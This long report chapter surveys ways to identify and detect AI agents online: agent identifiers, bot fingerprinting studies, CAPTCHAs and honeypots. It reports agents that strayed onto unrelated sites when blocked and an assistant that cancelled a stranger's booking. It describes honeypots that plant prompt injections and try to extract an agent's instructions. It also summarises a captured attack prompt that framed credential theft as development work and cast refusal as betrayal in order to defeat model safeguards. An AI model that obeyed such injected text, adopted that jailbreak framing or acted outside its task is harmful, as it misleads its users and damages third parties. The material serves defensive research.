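Web Bot Auth identifies an operator, or at most one of its products. A thousand copies of an assistant, each working for a different customer, can share a key. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, in their report for IAPS, want each separately running agent to have its own identifier, which would stay the same across sites. The agent would present it along with information about the underlying model, its developer, the person or organisation that authorised the agent, and what the agent may do. If one agent created others, their identifiers would record the connection. A registry would issue identifiers,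 confirm that they were valid and cancel them.

The report gives an invented example in which a hospital uses an agent to send claims to an insurer. The agent's identifier states that it may only submit claims, but the agent also starts asking for a patient's old insurance records. The insurer's security team sees that this is outside the agent's declared task, blocks the agent, and warns other healthcare organisations about its identifier. The team also contacts the hospital, which the identifier names. The hospital finds that the agent has read a malicious prompt, and shuts it down.

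The identifier in this story shows what the agent may do and whom to call, information that sites usually lack. Tang and Saadé want similar records for agents that pass work to each other, so that investigators can reconstruct how authority moved between them. Such records would have helped at Hugging Face, where some agents assigned work to others.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend starting with critical infrastructure, particularly healthcare and finance. They expect these industries to use agents early, and regulators there already have rules to build on. US healthcare systems, for example, must assign each user a unique name or number. Hospitals and banks are also large enough customers to persuade AI companies to issue identifiers. Governments could require the identifiers or help pay for them, since market pressure alone would probably work slowly.

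Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite evidence of the harm that attacks on these industries can do, including a study by Neprash and colleagues that associated ransomware attacks on hospitals with a 34–38% rise in inpatient deaths. This is a good reason to protect hospitals but a weaker one for identifiers because, as they concede, a ransomware gang that runs its own model won't register it. Identifiers would mainly help with legitimate agents that someone has hijacked or misused, as in the hospital example.

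Identifiers would also work better over an application programming interface (API), a channel built for programs, than on an ordinary web page. A hospital or bank can refuse any API request without an identifier, but an agent that operates a web page through a browser has no standard place to present one. Web Bot Auth is meant for websites that people use, and its charter excludes APIs, so the two proposals are partly complementary.

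The hardest problem is proving that the information attached to an identifier is true. A registry can confirm who received the identifier, but an operator could register one model and run another. Attestation could help. In one common form, a secure chip signs a statement of which software the computer has loaded, and the operator can't easily forge that statement. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider attestation feasible for AI companies and cloud providers in controlled settings, but it is not yet standard or widespread.

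Proving what the harness is doing will take longer to achieve. A fixed program can be checked once when it starts, but an agent keeps calling new tools, creating other agents and reading new text. Even perfect proof of which model and code were running would not have exposed the hospital's agent, because neither changed when it read the malicious prompt. The insurer caught it by comparing its behaviour with its declared task.

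### Privacy, gatekeepers and home-made agents

Some objections to identifying agents apply even if the technology works. At the Montréal meeting, Eric Rescorla defended anonymous browsing and wanted the group to protect sites from heavy traffic without singling out particular bots. Daniel Gillmor imagined Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, sending a bot to see what prices a shop shows to anonymous customers. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices.

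Meunier and Major answer that nobody has to sign, and that a key should identify a company or a product, not an individual. This is only a partial answer, because bots would in practice have to sign if most sites turned unsigned ones away.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that hides which bot is visiting a site. An organisation called an anchor issues an endorsement to each operator that meets its conditions. The operator's bot then proves to a site that it holds a valid endorsement, using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof that reveals nothing else. In return, the bot gets a credential that allows a limited number of requests. A code in the proof stops the bot from using the same endorsement to collect a second credential at that site in the same period. The site can limit each bot's traffic and see which anchor vetted it, but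 can't tell apart the operators that anchor has endorsed.

The Consumer Reports bot could get into the shop this way without giving its name, though the shop might still show it different prices because it was a bot. But sites can't use the system to block a particular bot or keep a record of its behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that some attacks, including bulk use of stolen passwords, become harder to detect. The system would also be a poor fit for a counter-agent. The anchor can't connect a visit to the endorsement it issued, so nobody could use the credential to find and warn a misbehaving agent's operator.

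Other critics worry about who would decide which bots to trust. Web Bot Auth needs no central authority, because any domain can publish a key and any server can check it. But it doesn't settle which operators deserve access, and many site owners will probably leave that choice to the network provider that already filters their traffic. Cloudflare, which employs one of the draft's two authors, is among the largest of these providers and sells tools for controlling bots. Gillmor feared that if attackers and defenders kept adapting to each other despite the scheme, its main result would be easier access for well-funded companies. Nottingham, who presented the case for the work, acknowledged that reputations built over time could favour established bots.

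The charter requires the group to avoid creating bottlenecks, but excludes bots' reputations from its work. The IETF therefore doesn't decide which bots to favor, and leaves that choice to companies with a commercial interest in it. Anonymous credentials wouldn't solve this problem, because anchors would then decide whom to accept. An anchor might accept only registered companies, or charge $100. Rescorla and Barnes think the system would work most simply with a small number of anchors, and a large network provider could become one of them.

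Small operators and hobbyists have the most to lose by identifying their agents. Anyone can run an open-source harness such as OpenClaw at home, and many of these agents will never have an identifier. Signing costs little, since the software is free and the operator needs only a domain and a pair of keys. However, a key used by only one person's agent identifies that person at every site the agent visits. This gives small operators and hobbyists, who have the least need to be identified, a good reason not to sign.

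Mittelsteadt and colleagues reply that identifiers would be useful even if only some agents had them, because defenders could set known agents aside and concentrate on the rest. That works as long as defenders do not treat the rest as intruders. The rest would include both a home-made assistant booking a table and an attacker's agent, and a counter-agent would have to tell them apart by their behavior.

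## Recognising agents that do not identify themselves

Some websites already use bot management software, which classifies visitors without relying on how they identify themselves. Vendors designed it to distinguish people from scripts. AI agents are harder to classify because they often use an ordinary browser and do the same tasks as a person.

### From request to decision

A typical bot-management system handles a visit in five steps:

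1. It checks an allow-list. If a visitor uses the name of a known bot, the system checks whether the network address belongs to that bot's operator, and lets genuine ones through.
2. It takes a technical fingerprint, a set of traits that marks traffic as coming from a given kind of software. The traits come from the connection, the request headers and the browser.
3. It records behaviour, such as how the visitor moves the mouse, types and scrolls, and which pages it opens in what order.
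4. It combines the evidence into a score for how likely it is that software is in control.
5. It acts on the score according to the site's settings. It can allow the visit, log it for later review, slow it down, set a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, or block it.

The allow-list alone exposes many crude impostors. Fastly, which filters traffic for other websites, labels requests that pass the allow-list check as "verified bot". Its *AI Bot Cosplay* describes one day when Fastly's customers received 6.3 million requests that used the names of AI bots but came from the wrong addresses and probed for passwords and other private files.

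Administrators mostly see labels like this one, scores and rule names, all of which can mislead. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browser-operating agents on a test site with both of Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots switched on. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and had probably identified itself. The other six finished their tasks. During visits by Anthropic's Claude extension, a rule called "ClaudeBot" blocked some requests that came from Anthropic's servers, but the extension continued to run on the user's computer. An administrator who saw only the rule's name could have concluded that the site had blocked Claude.

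### What each layer of evidence shows

A server can collect the first evidence before a visitor requests a page, from the unencrypted message that the visitor's software sends to open an encrypted connection. This message lists the encryption methods and options the software supports. Different software sends different lists, and a widely used tool called JA4 condenses each list into a short code that the server can compare with earlier ones. A scripted bot built on a simple download program stands out because its list doesn't match any browser's. But an AI agent that operates Chrome sends Chrome's list, so this evidence is weak against agents that run on a user's own computer.

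The server then reads the headers, which include details such as the browser's version and the user's preferred language. These details are consistent in a real browser, but automation software often sends contradictory ones. For example, one header may identify the browser as Microsoft Edge while another identifies it as a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window.

Once a page has loaded, its scripts can read traits of the browser and the machine, including the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. The simplest bots can't run these scripts, so they return nothing. Agents return the traits, but the machines that AI companies rent for them can be unusually alike. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, and a French team independently found the same two values. The agent sometimes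 reported that it was running on a Mac, yet pasted text with the keyboard shortcut used on Windows and Linux.

Behavioural evidence takes the longest to collect. People type unevenly and often press one key before releasing the last. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents. Some pasted whole passages, and others typed with only a few thousandths of a second between keys. With all seven, the pointer jumped straight to each button instead of moving across the page.

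Many scripted bots would show the same jumps, since some agents' harnesses use the same automation tools. But a script fills in the same fields in the same order every time, whereas an agent reads the page, pauses while its language model chooses a step, and may choose differently on the next visit. An agent's behaviour also depends on how it reads the page. On one test page, a button appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel, and only two of six agents clicked it. Those two relied on the page's underlying code or structure, while the other four worked mainly from screenshots.

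### Two studies from June 2026

Two research teams measured how well these layers work together. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested six agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. They also tested six older tools, from simple download programs to software that controls a browser by script. The team built a set of test sites, one unprotected and the rest behind different defences. Each site showed a large clock and a short form. Most agents had to submit the form with a code that changed on every visit, which proved that they had seen the live page.

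The researchers collected 1,383 usable visits in January and February. They trained a classifier on 80% of the browser-based visits and tested it on the rest, using only technical traits, not behaviour.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also tested six agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each made 30 visits to a seven-page site designed to bring out differences in behaviour. One page had a button that did nothing, and another delayed its response to a click. Thirty people visited the same pages, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on the same language model, so the differences between those three came from the harness, and identifying the model takes other methods.

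The table shows how often each team's classifier named the right kind of visitor.

| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | – |
| Opening of the encrypted connection | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Headers | – | 82.0% |
| Browser traits, including headers | 93.1% | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 85.7% |
| Behaviour on the page | – | 100% |
| All layers combined | 99.3% | 100% |

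Kang and colleagues' classifier could not recognise Google's agent from its connection alone or its headers alone, because both closely resembled those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. It could tell the three apart perfectly by their behaviour. Browser Use was easy to recognise by its headers, since 89% of its requests carried combinations that no real browser would send.

The near-perfect totals are less impressive than they look because the human visitors in Fayolle and colleagues' test were the researchers themselves, using two Linux computers. One advantage was that several of the agents ran on the same computers, so the classifier couldn't distinguish them from people by their hardware. But the test can't show how well the classifier would work with the variety of people and devices that visit a public website.

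Kang and colleagues recruited more people but had them use a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so the classifier could partly recognise humans by recognising that laptop. When the team removed the traits most likely to reveal the source, the classifier became worse at recognising people from the connection, though behaviour still gave a perfect result. The behavioural evidence had a different weakness, because it included which test pages a visitor had reached, and four of the six agents skipped the last scenario on every visit. A real site can't rely on agents skipping pages that people visit. With only 30 people, even a perfect result is compatible with a system that wrongly flags almost one person in ten.

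Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They collected 1,000 visits from each of their seven agents and had 56 students do the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They then trained the classifier on two tasks and measured its F1 score on the third. The F1 score is 1 when a classifier labels every visit correctly. With behaviour alone, the score fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. When the classifier also used browser traits, the score stayed above 0.93. Behaviour that identifies an agent on one site may therefore identify it poorly on another, but adding browser traits makes up for much of the loss.

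A site that wants to stop an intruder, rather than study it afterwards, also needs to identify it quickly. Kang and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests, relying mostly on headers and connection data. Wang and colleagues' classifier needed about a minute of behaviour and browser data to reach its best performance. Kang and colleagues suggest putting a page with nothing sensitive on it in front of protected content, to give the classifier time to work.

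All three classifiers assigned each visitor to one of the kinds in their training data. A rogue agent with a home-made harness would not be one of those kinds, so the classifier would have to label it as the nearest one, which might be "human".

### How long a fingerprint lasts

None of the three teams trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on a later one, so these studies don't show how quickly accuracy declines. It may decline quickly, since several tools changed noticeably during Fayolle and colleagues' four months of data collection. Wang and colleagues saw little change in most agents, but ChatGPT Agent produced several different browser fingerprints over time.

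A user's instruction can change a trait that a detector relies on, even without an update to the agent. In the forum task, Wang and colleagues instructed every agent to type its post key by key instead of pasting it. Some agents already typed that way. Only Claude changed its method in response, from filling in the whole field at once to pressing individual keys, faster than any person could. Wang and colleagues never saw an agent move the mouse pointer continuously, but Kang and colleagues recorded pointer movement between clicks from the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The choice of products may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues tested no Google agent, and from Anthropic they tested a browser extension, while Kang and colleagues tested an agent built to operate a whole computer.

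The agents in use also change quickly. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, OpenAI withdrew its Atlas browser, one of the seven agents in Wang and colleagues' study, in August. Meta launched Muse in September, and by October it made 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counted on its customers' sites. None of the three studies includes Muse. HUMAN Security recognises Muse through its own research and by checking digital signatures, but hasn't published how many visits it detects by each method.

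### What disguise changes

Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the detection company Resemble AI, sorts agents into three groups: declared agents, which identify themselves; undeclared agents, which don't but leave the usual traces of automation; and disguised agents, which alter their traits to resemble an ordinary visitor. Ahmed considers disguised agents nearly impossible to detect with fingerprint-based tools (Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*).

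Fayolle and colleagues found that the built-in stealth modes of Crawl4AI and Browser Use often made the agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth mode got past one defence that had stopped the ordinary version, but failed at two that the ordinary version had passed. It changed some browser traits without changing others to match, and reported a value for one setting that no real browser uses. Browser Use's stealth mode sent its traffic from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation, whereas the normal cloud version mostly used addresses that looked like home connections.

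A disguise has to be consistent across all the layers. A false browser version in the headers can contradict what a script reads from the browser, and both can contradict the way the connection opened. Each extra trait that a disguise changes could introduce another contradiction. Kang and colleagues reason that headers and timing are moderately hard to fake, human behaviour is harder, and the opening of the connection is hardest because faking it would require rebuilding part of the browser. They didn't test this against a disguised agent. Their argument also doesn't cover an agent that runs a genuine copy of Chrome on a home computer. Such an agent has the right connection, headers and address without faking anything, so only its behaviour and a few browser traits remain as evidence.

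The stealth modes in the study were also public products that anyone could examine. A well-funded attacker would build its own stealth mode and test it against commercial detectors before using it. The results show that disguise is difficult, but they can't measure how often it succeeds, because undetected agents aren't counted.

Network addresses are losing their usefulness for recognising agents faster than other signals. Ahmed expects location and address data to be useless as a sign of a human visitor within six months. Ahmed's company sells an alternative, but the French data also suggest that these signals are unreliable. Browser Use's cloud version visited from 35 different networks and Skyvern from 34, and the reputation service the researchers used classed only 1–2% of these visits as coming from data centres.

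### The fleet at the telecom carrier

Some agents become recognisable only when many visits are examined together. Help Net Security reports a case from Cequence, which provides bot detection for a major telecom carrier. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal AI agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on the carrier's websites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in through the carrier's two-step login, looked at bills, checked the trade-in value of an old phone and put new devices in the shopping cart. They presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

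When a new version of that browser came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. In the suspicious stream, the new version went from almost no traffic to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. Customers update at different times, depending on when they restart their computers, so a jump like this suggests that one operator manages all the browsers and updated them together.

A rough calculation shows why the group matters. Suppose customers updated at a steady rate, so that a seventh of them had the new version after two days, and the fleet made 1% of all visits. A single visit with the new version would then have only about a 6% chance of coming from the fleet. But if someone picks out ten visits that seem related, the chance that ten unrelated customers would all have the new version is (1/7)^10, or about one in 280 million.

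Picking out the ten visits is difficult. The analysts already had a distinct stream to examine, and without one, the fleet's rapid update would have been lost among the updates of the carrier's other customers. The method also works only when a new browser version comes out. A sudden jump to that version suggests that the browsers are centrally managed, but it doesn't show that an AI is using them, since a large employer that updates all its office computers overnight would produce a similar jump. The launch date and the errands make an AI agent the likelier explanation here, but the operator has not confirmed it in the published account.

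Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. This was reasonable because the agents passed the two-step login and behaved like customers. They may well have had their users' permission, and blocking them would have turned away people who wanted to buy phones.

The same kind of grouping works on hostile traffic. Fastly traced 94% of the 6.3 million impostor requests it found to about 1,600 addresses, nearly all at one cloud provider. Most of these addresses rotated through the same dozen bot names, and all of them used the same list of 96 file names. They reached more than 100,000 sites but sent each one fewer than 60 requests on average, few enough for a single administrator to dismiss as background noise. Ahmed similarly recommends looking for many sessions with the same goal, which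 could indicate a coordinated swarm.

### CAPTCHAs and proof of work

When a score is inconclusive, a site can give the visitor a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, a test that people should pass and software should fail. Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to read distorted text. Many now run in the background and judge visitors by their cursor movements, cookies and browser traits.

With proof of work, the site sends the visitor's browser a puzzle but does not try to recognise whether the visitor is a person. The browser can solve the puzzle only by trial and error, for example by finding a number that produces a code starting with a certain number of zeros. If each character of the code can take 16 values and the first four must be zero, the browser needs 16^4, or 65,536, attempts on average. The server can check the answer with a single calculation.

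The computing time a visitor spends on puzzles depends on how many visits it makes. If a puzzle takes one second, a person barely notices it, but a crawler that has to solve one for each of a million visits needs more than 11 days of computing time. An AI agent doing a small task makes only a few visits, so it needs as little computing time as a person's browser does.

Fayolle and colleagues tested several of these defences. The table counts each combination of agent, model and mode as a separate set-up.

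| Defence | What it checks | Scripted tools that got through (of 6) | AI agent set-ups that got through (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anubis | Proof of work | 3 | 16 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | Browser traits and behaviour, in the background | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | Suspicious traffic and known AI bots | 6 | 13 |
| Google reCAPTCHA v3 | Cursor movements, cookies and browsing history | 3 | 10 |
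| Prosopo CAPTCHA | A challenge that the visitor may have to click | 0 | 4 |

Most of these defences stopped scripts better than agents. OpenClaw passed every test with both models tested, and Claude for Chrome did so with one of its two. The Prosopo CAPTCHA was the most effective, because an agent had to both understand and operate the challenge. With its other model, Claude for Chrome found the right place on the page but failed to click it. These results date from early 2026, and newer models probably do better.

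Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode let even the crudest tools through. The researchers think this happened because they tested from university IP addresses, which had a good reputation. It might have blocked the same tools if they had run from a data centre.

Turnstile kept ChatGPT Agent waiting indefinitely without refusing it. The agent sometimes gave up and sometimes looked for another way round. In a few extremely rare cases, agents in the study left the test sites and visited someone else's website, though the researchers found no harm. A challenge can therefore push an agent into behaviour that its user did not ask for. Telling the agents to change their approach when blocked did not improve their overall success.

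The effect on human visitors is less well documented. Those in the study passed every test, but they were the researchers themselves, and nobody measured the delay or how many ordinary users would have given up. Fayolle and colleagues warn that several CAPTCHAs in a row could make a site considerably harder to use. Background checks require less effort from visitors but collect more information about them. Attackers can still pay people to solve the challenges.

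Some companies are replacing puzzles with proof from the visitor's device. Compare the Cloud's *Cequence Launches Behavioural Bot Detection and Biometric Verification Built for Agentic AI* describes a product that uses a secure chip in a phone or computer to confirm a biometric check, in place of a CAPTCHA or a texted code. This should be much harder for an agent on a rented machine to pass, because the agent lacks the customer's device, face and fingerprint. But a legitimate assistant would also have to wait for its user to complete the check, so the method is better suited to approving a payment than to opening a page.

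### Judging what a visitor does

Bot scores can miss hostile traffic even when the attack is large. At one global consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. In a blog post on what appears to be the same campaign, Cequence (2026) says it detected the visitors by how they handled cookies, the order of their steps and how they spread their traffic. Cequence sells this kind of analysis, and its figures don't show how many real customers it blocked by mistake.

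The reasoning behind the method is sound, though. An agent can disguise its name, address and typing speed without hindering its goal, but it still has to carry out the harmful act. An agent testing stolen passwords has to submit them, and most will be wrong. An agent emptying an account has to make a payment or change who receives one. Attackers can space out their attempts or spread them over more addresses, but this makes the attack slower or more expensive.

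Judging conduct also avoids having to decide whether a visitor is a human or a bot, a distinction that has become less useful. HUMAN Security (2026) describes this change as a move from "bot or not" to "trust or not". At the telecom carrier, the traffic came from bots, but blocking it would have blocked paying customers' assistants. At the consumer brand, the usual scores mostly misclassified the source of the login attempts, which were abusive whether people or software made them.

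Cequence therefore advises sites to let most visitors browse freely and to add checks to important actions, such as payments and changes to who controls an account. A site can do this without first classifying each visitor. The checks also limit what an agent can do if it gets past every detector, or if a legitimate one misreads its instructions.

Monitoring behaviour works poorly when a single harmful action looks normal. The gym assistant that cancelled a stranger's booking sent one valid request, and its timing and volume would not have stood out. The gym needed a rule that only the member who made a booking could cancel it. Without such a rule, a monitoring system has nothing to check the request against.

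A counter-agent also needs technical fingerprints, because conduct alone rarely shows that a visitor is an AI agent. An administrator can block a flood of login attempts with stolen passwords without knowing what sent them. But a warning to an AI developer is useful only if it gives some reason to think that the developer's agent was involved, and fingerprints are the best evidence of that.

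## Decoys that expose AI agents

Detection software on a working website has to find a few intruders among many legitimate visitors. A honeypot avoids this problem because it has no legitimate visitors. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect its alerts to include almost no false positives (harmless visits flagged by mistake). If an online shop receives a million harmless visits a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, its administrators get 1,000 false alarms a day. A decoy server inside the shop's network might go months without a visit, so even a single visit would be worth investigating.

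Decoys were used to catch intruders long before AI agents existed. In 1986 Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had got into the computers of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Defenders now place decoys inside networks to catch intruders moving from machine to machine, and on the open internet to study attackers. Amazon's MadPot network has tens of thousands of sensors that imitate cloud systems.

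Some visitors to a decoy on the open internet are harmless, such as search engines that catalogue connected devices. The bigger difficulty for a counter-agent is telling AI agents from scripts. Many hostile visitors are scripts that try common passwords on one machine after another, and an AI agent can do the same. Contact with a decoy is good evidence that a visitor is unwelcome, but it doesn't show whether the visitor is an AI agent.

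### Hidden text and response times

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built a honeypot to distinguish AI agents from the scripts and people attacking it. Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe the design in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They started with Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates a server accepting logins over SSH, the usual protocol for controlling a machine remotely. They gave it a vulnerable version of SSH and changed default settings that might have revealed it as a decoy. To attract attackers, they ran it on ten network addresses in various countries and listed it on Shodan and Censys, two search engines for exposed machines. They also gave it sensitive-looking names, including one that suggested an Israeli government defence project.

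The honeypot tests its visitors in four steps:

1. It shows them text addressed to a language model. The greeting, for example, asks the model to run a made-up command, "cat8193", before continuing with its task. Similar messages appear in files and in the output of ordinary commands.
2. Some messages include a question. One requires the visitor to add the name of the first US president to the command, which a person or a language model can do but an ordinary script can't.
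3. If the visitor complies, the honeypot tries to obtain its original instructions, for instance by requesting a poem about its purpose on the server.
4. It measures how quickly the visitor responds. Palisade's own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read the text and type an answer.

Reworr and Volkov chose this order after testing different messages on an agent running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A note that seemed to come from the agent's user worked better than a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions. Requests for the agent's instructions succeeded less often, so they kept those for visitors that had already complied with something else.

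Speed alone doesn't reveal an AI agent, because most of the bots that attacked the honeypot also responded within 1.7 seconds. It only helps rule out people among the visitors that followed the hidden text. The results of the two tests can combine in four ways.

| Follows the hidden text | Responds within about 1.7 seconds | Likeliest visitor | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | AI agent | A script written for this particular trap |
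| Yes | No | A person who played along, or a slow AI agent | An agent whose operator approves each step |
| No | Yes | Scripted bot | An AI agent that ignores the text |
| No | No | A person | A slow script, or a slow agent that ignores the text |

Palisade counts a visitor that follows the text as a potential AI agent, and as a confirmed one if it also responds quickly. One visitor did both, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but didn't reveal its instructions. An earlier visitor followed the text but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

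### What the honeypot caught and missed

By January 2025, after about three months, the honeypot had recorded 8,130,731 attempts to interact with it and 8 potential AI agents, or about one per million attempts. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the totals had risen by early 2026 to more than 21 million attempts and 14 potential agents, 3 of them confirmed.

The later period therefore produced six new cases in about 13 million attempts, roughly half the earlier rate, even though AI agents had become more capable and more common. With so few cases, the drop could be due to chance. It could also mean that newer models ignored the hidden text, or that attackers were using their agents on more valuable targets.

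These rates are also a poor measure of how many attackers use AI. A single script can make thousands of attempts, whereas an agent may need only a few, so agents probably made up a larger share of attackers than of attempts.

The honeypot covered a tiny part of the internet. IPv4, the older and still widely used address system, has about 3.7 billion public addresses. An agent that tried a million of them at random would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching one of Palisade's ten addresses. Agents with a particular target, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, would have no reason to visit. Decoys can cover a much larger share of a private network. If 5 of a company's 100 machines are decoys and an intruder tries 20 at random, the intruder has about a 68% chance of reaching at least one decoy.

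The honeypot would also have missed some agents. If an agent writes a scanning script and leaves it to run, no language model reads the greeting, and the visit looks like any other script's. Reworr and Volkov designed the tests for fully autonomous agents, not for tools that use AI in only part of an attack. The time limit is probably less reliable now too, because many newer models reason at length before acting, so an agent might respond as slowly as a person.

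Mittelsteadt and colleagues concluded from the low count that hacking agents did not yet play a significant part in real attacks. They also noted that most of the honeypot's traffic was probably opportunistic scanning of low-value targets. This makes their conclusion weak, since a well-resourced attacker would be unlikely to use an agent on an anonymous server with a poor password.

### Decoys for models that refuse injected text

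Palisade's first test works only if a model obeys text left by a stranger, and AI companies increasingly train their models not to. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two designers of early honeypots based on prompt injection, accepts that such honeypots face increasingly capable defences.

A failed injection can also reveal the decoy. In *Honeyval* (2026), Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues had language models imitate 16 small web applications and let AI hacking agents attack them. On average, the agents recognised 24% of the honeypots as decoys. When the researchers told the honeypot's model to attempt careful prompt injections, the figure rose to 50%, and the average length of an attack fell from 78.5 requests to 49.1. Many of the injections failed. The honeypots sometimes put injected text even into their answers to harmless requests, which made them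 less convincing.

A decoy can instead offer the agent something it is already looking for. Thinkst, a company that sells decoys called Canaries, released one for AI agents in September 2026. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a web server on a company's internal network that greets visiting agents and offers to help them. To keep the exchange going, the agent has to answer questions, such as what it plans to do next, which systems it will target and which user account it is running under. The server doesn't need its own language model because it only sends prepared questions and enough encouragement to keep the agent answering.

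An ordinary script can't answer such questions, so a sensible reply is strong evidence of a language model. The text offers help and doesn't tell the agent to abandon its task, so a model trained to reject such orders may still accept it. Administrators can also leave "breadcrumbs", short files on a shared drive or internal wiki that point to the decoy.

Thinkst reports that agents fell for the decoy every time in its own tests, which used a range of open and commercial models. Thinkst sells the product and doesn't say how many trials it ran, so the result is hard to assess. The alert is more reliable than the details an agent supplies in it. One agent invented an identifying key for its machine. An administrator therefore shouldn't accuse anyone based on a name or address that an agent supplied.

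Pasquini and colleagues use a related method. One of their decoys requires a written explanation before it releases deployment credentials, and the wording of the explanation can help identify the model behind the attack.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents the most varied set of decoys, with 15 techniques grouped into 6 strategies, most of which don't rely on prompt injection. The title names three uses of deception. Cloaking hides real assets behind misleading information, honey exposes an agent by offering bait that only a language model would take, and traps keep the agent occupied, for example in a loop. The techniques exploit weaknesses of language models, including biases, limited memory and the way they split text into pieces called tokens. This splitting can make a model read some special characters differently from a person, so a defender can write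 text that affects only the model.

The researchers tested the techniques on 11 machines from "capture the flag" exercises, in which an attacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The techniques protected all 11 without relying on inside knowledge of the attacking agents. The researchers also released a tool called CHeaT that inserts the traps automatically. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and protecting a machine doesn't always mean detecting its attacker, since an agent that gets lost in misleading information may give up without triggering an alarm. Some of the techniques also attack the agent's own computer, which a counter-agent that only warns would not do.

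### A honeypot that posed as a model

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught an attack tool with a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers seek out such services to run models at the owner's expense, without needing an account that an AI company could ban. This is called "LLMjacking". Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that researchers found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, which doesn't require a password by default.

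The honeypot took advantage of the separation between model and harness. Whenever a harness needs the model to choose a step, it has to send the model its instructions and a description of the available tools. If a decoy takes the model's place, the defender receives this information instead.

Symantec received the operators' entire working prompt this way, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The prompt defined about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning the internet, breaking into common web software, copying databases and controlling a network of infected machines. It allowed the model to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, the model was supposed to keep finding and infecting targets and installing programs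 that mine cryptocurrency.

Part of the prompt was meant to overcome the safeguards of commercial models. It described reading passwords and configuration files as ordinary development work, banned words such as "illegal" from replies, and cast the model as a devoted companion for whom refusal would be a betrayal. A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a script that would have installed mining software, apparently on servers for security cameras.

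Websites can rarely observe intent, but this evidence shows what the operators wanted the agent to do and that they had authorised it to act alone. It doesn't show what the agent achieved. The honeypot caught only a harness looking for a model, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the honeypot didn't execute any of the attacker's tools. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes the agent as having installed miners, stolen credentials and recruited other AI systems, but also says that Symantec gave no number of victims.

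The honeypot also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from visitors looking for open AI services, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. These numbers don't show how many visitors were AI agents, since a simple scanner can do all three.

Other companies have had similar results. In an earlier case, the cloud security company Sysdig captured the complete design of an attack tool because the tool sent its full instructions with every request. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents and services that the security company Zenity set up to observe real attacks. Infobae reports that between March and May 2026, Zenity's sensors detected three operators taking control of exposed model servers. One operator sent a 140,000-character message that loaded an attack program and directed it at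 a working French auction site.

That message is especially relevant to a counter-agent because it identified a victim. Most honeypots reveal only attacks on themselves, but a decoy that poses as a model can reveal an attack on another organisation while the attacker is still planning it, which might leave time to warn the target.

### Honeytokens and bait for a self-sustaining agent

A decoy can also be a single item, known as a honeytoken, that raises an alert when someone uses it. For example, an administrator can create a password that opens nothing, store it where an intruder might look, and set the login system to send an alert if anyone tries it. If each hiding place has a different password, the alert also shows which file or machine the intruder has read.

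Honeytokens work well against AI attack agents because the agents often need credentials to get further. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used stolen credentials, so a fake credential stored among the real ones might have given the administrators an early warning. But a person using the fake credential would have set off the same alert. The administrators would have needed another test, such as Thinkst's questions, to learn that the intruder was an AI agent.

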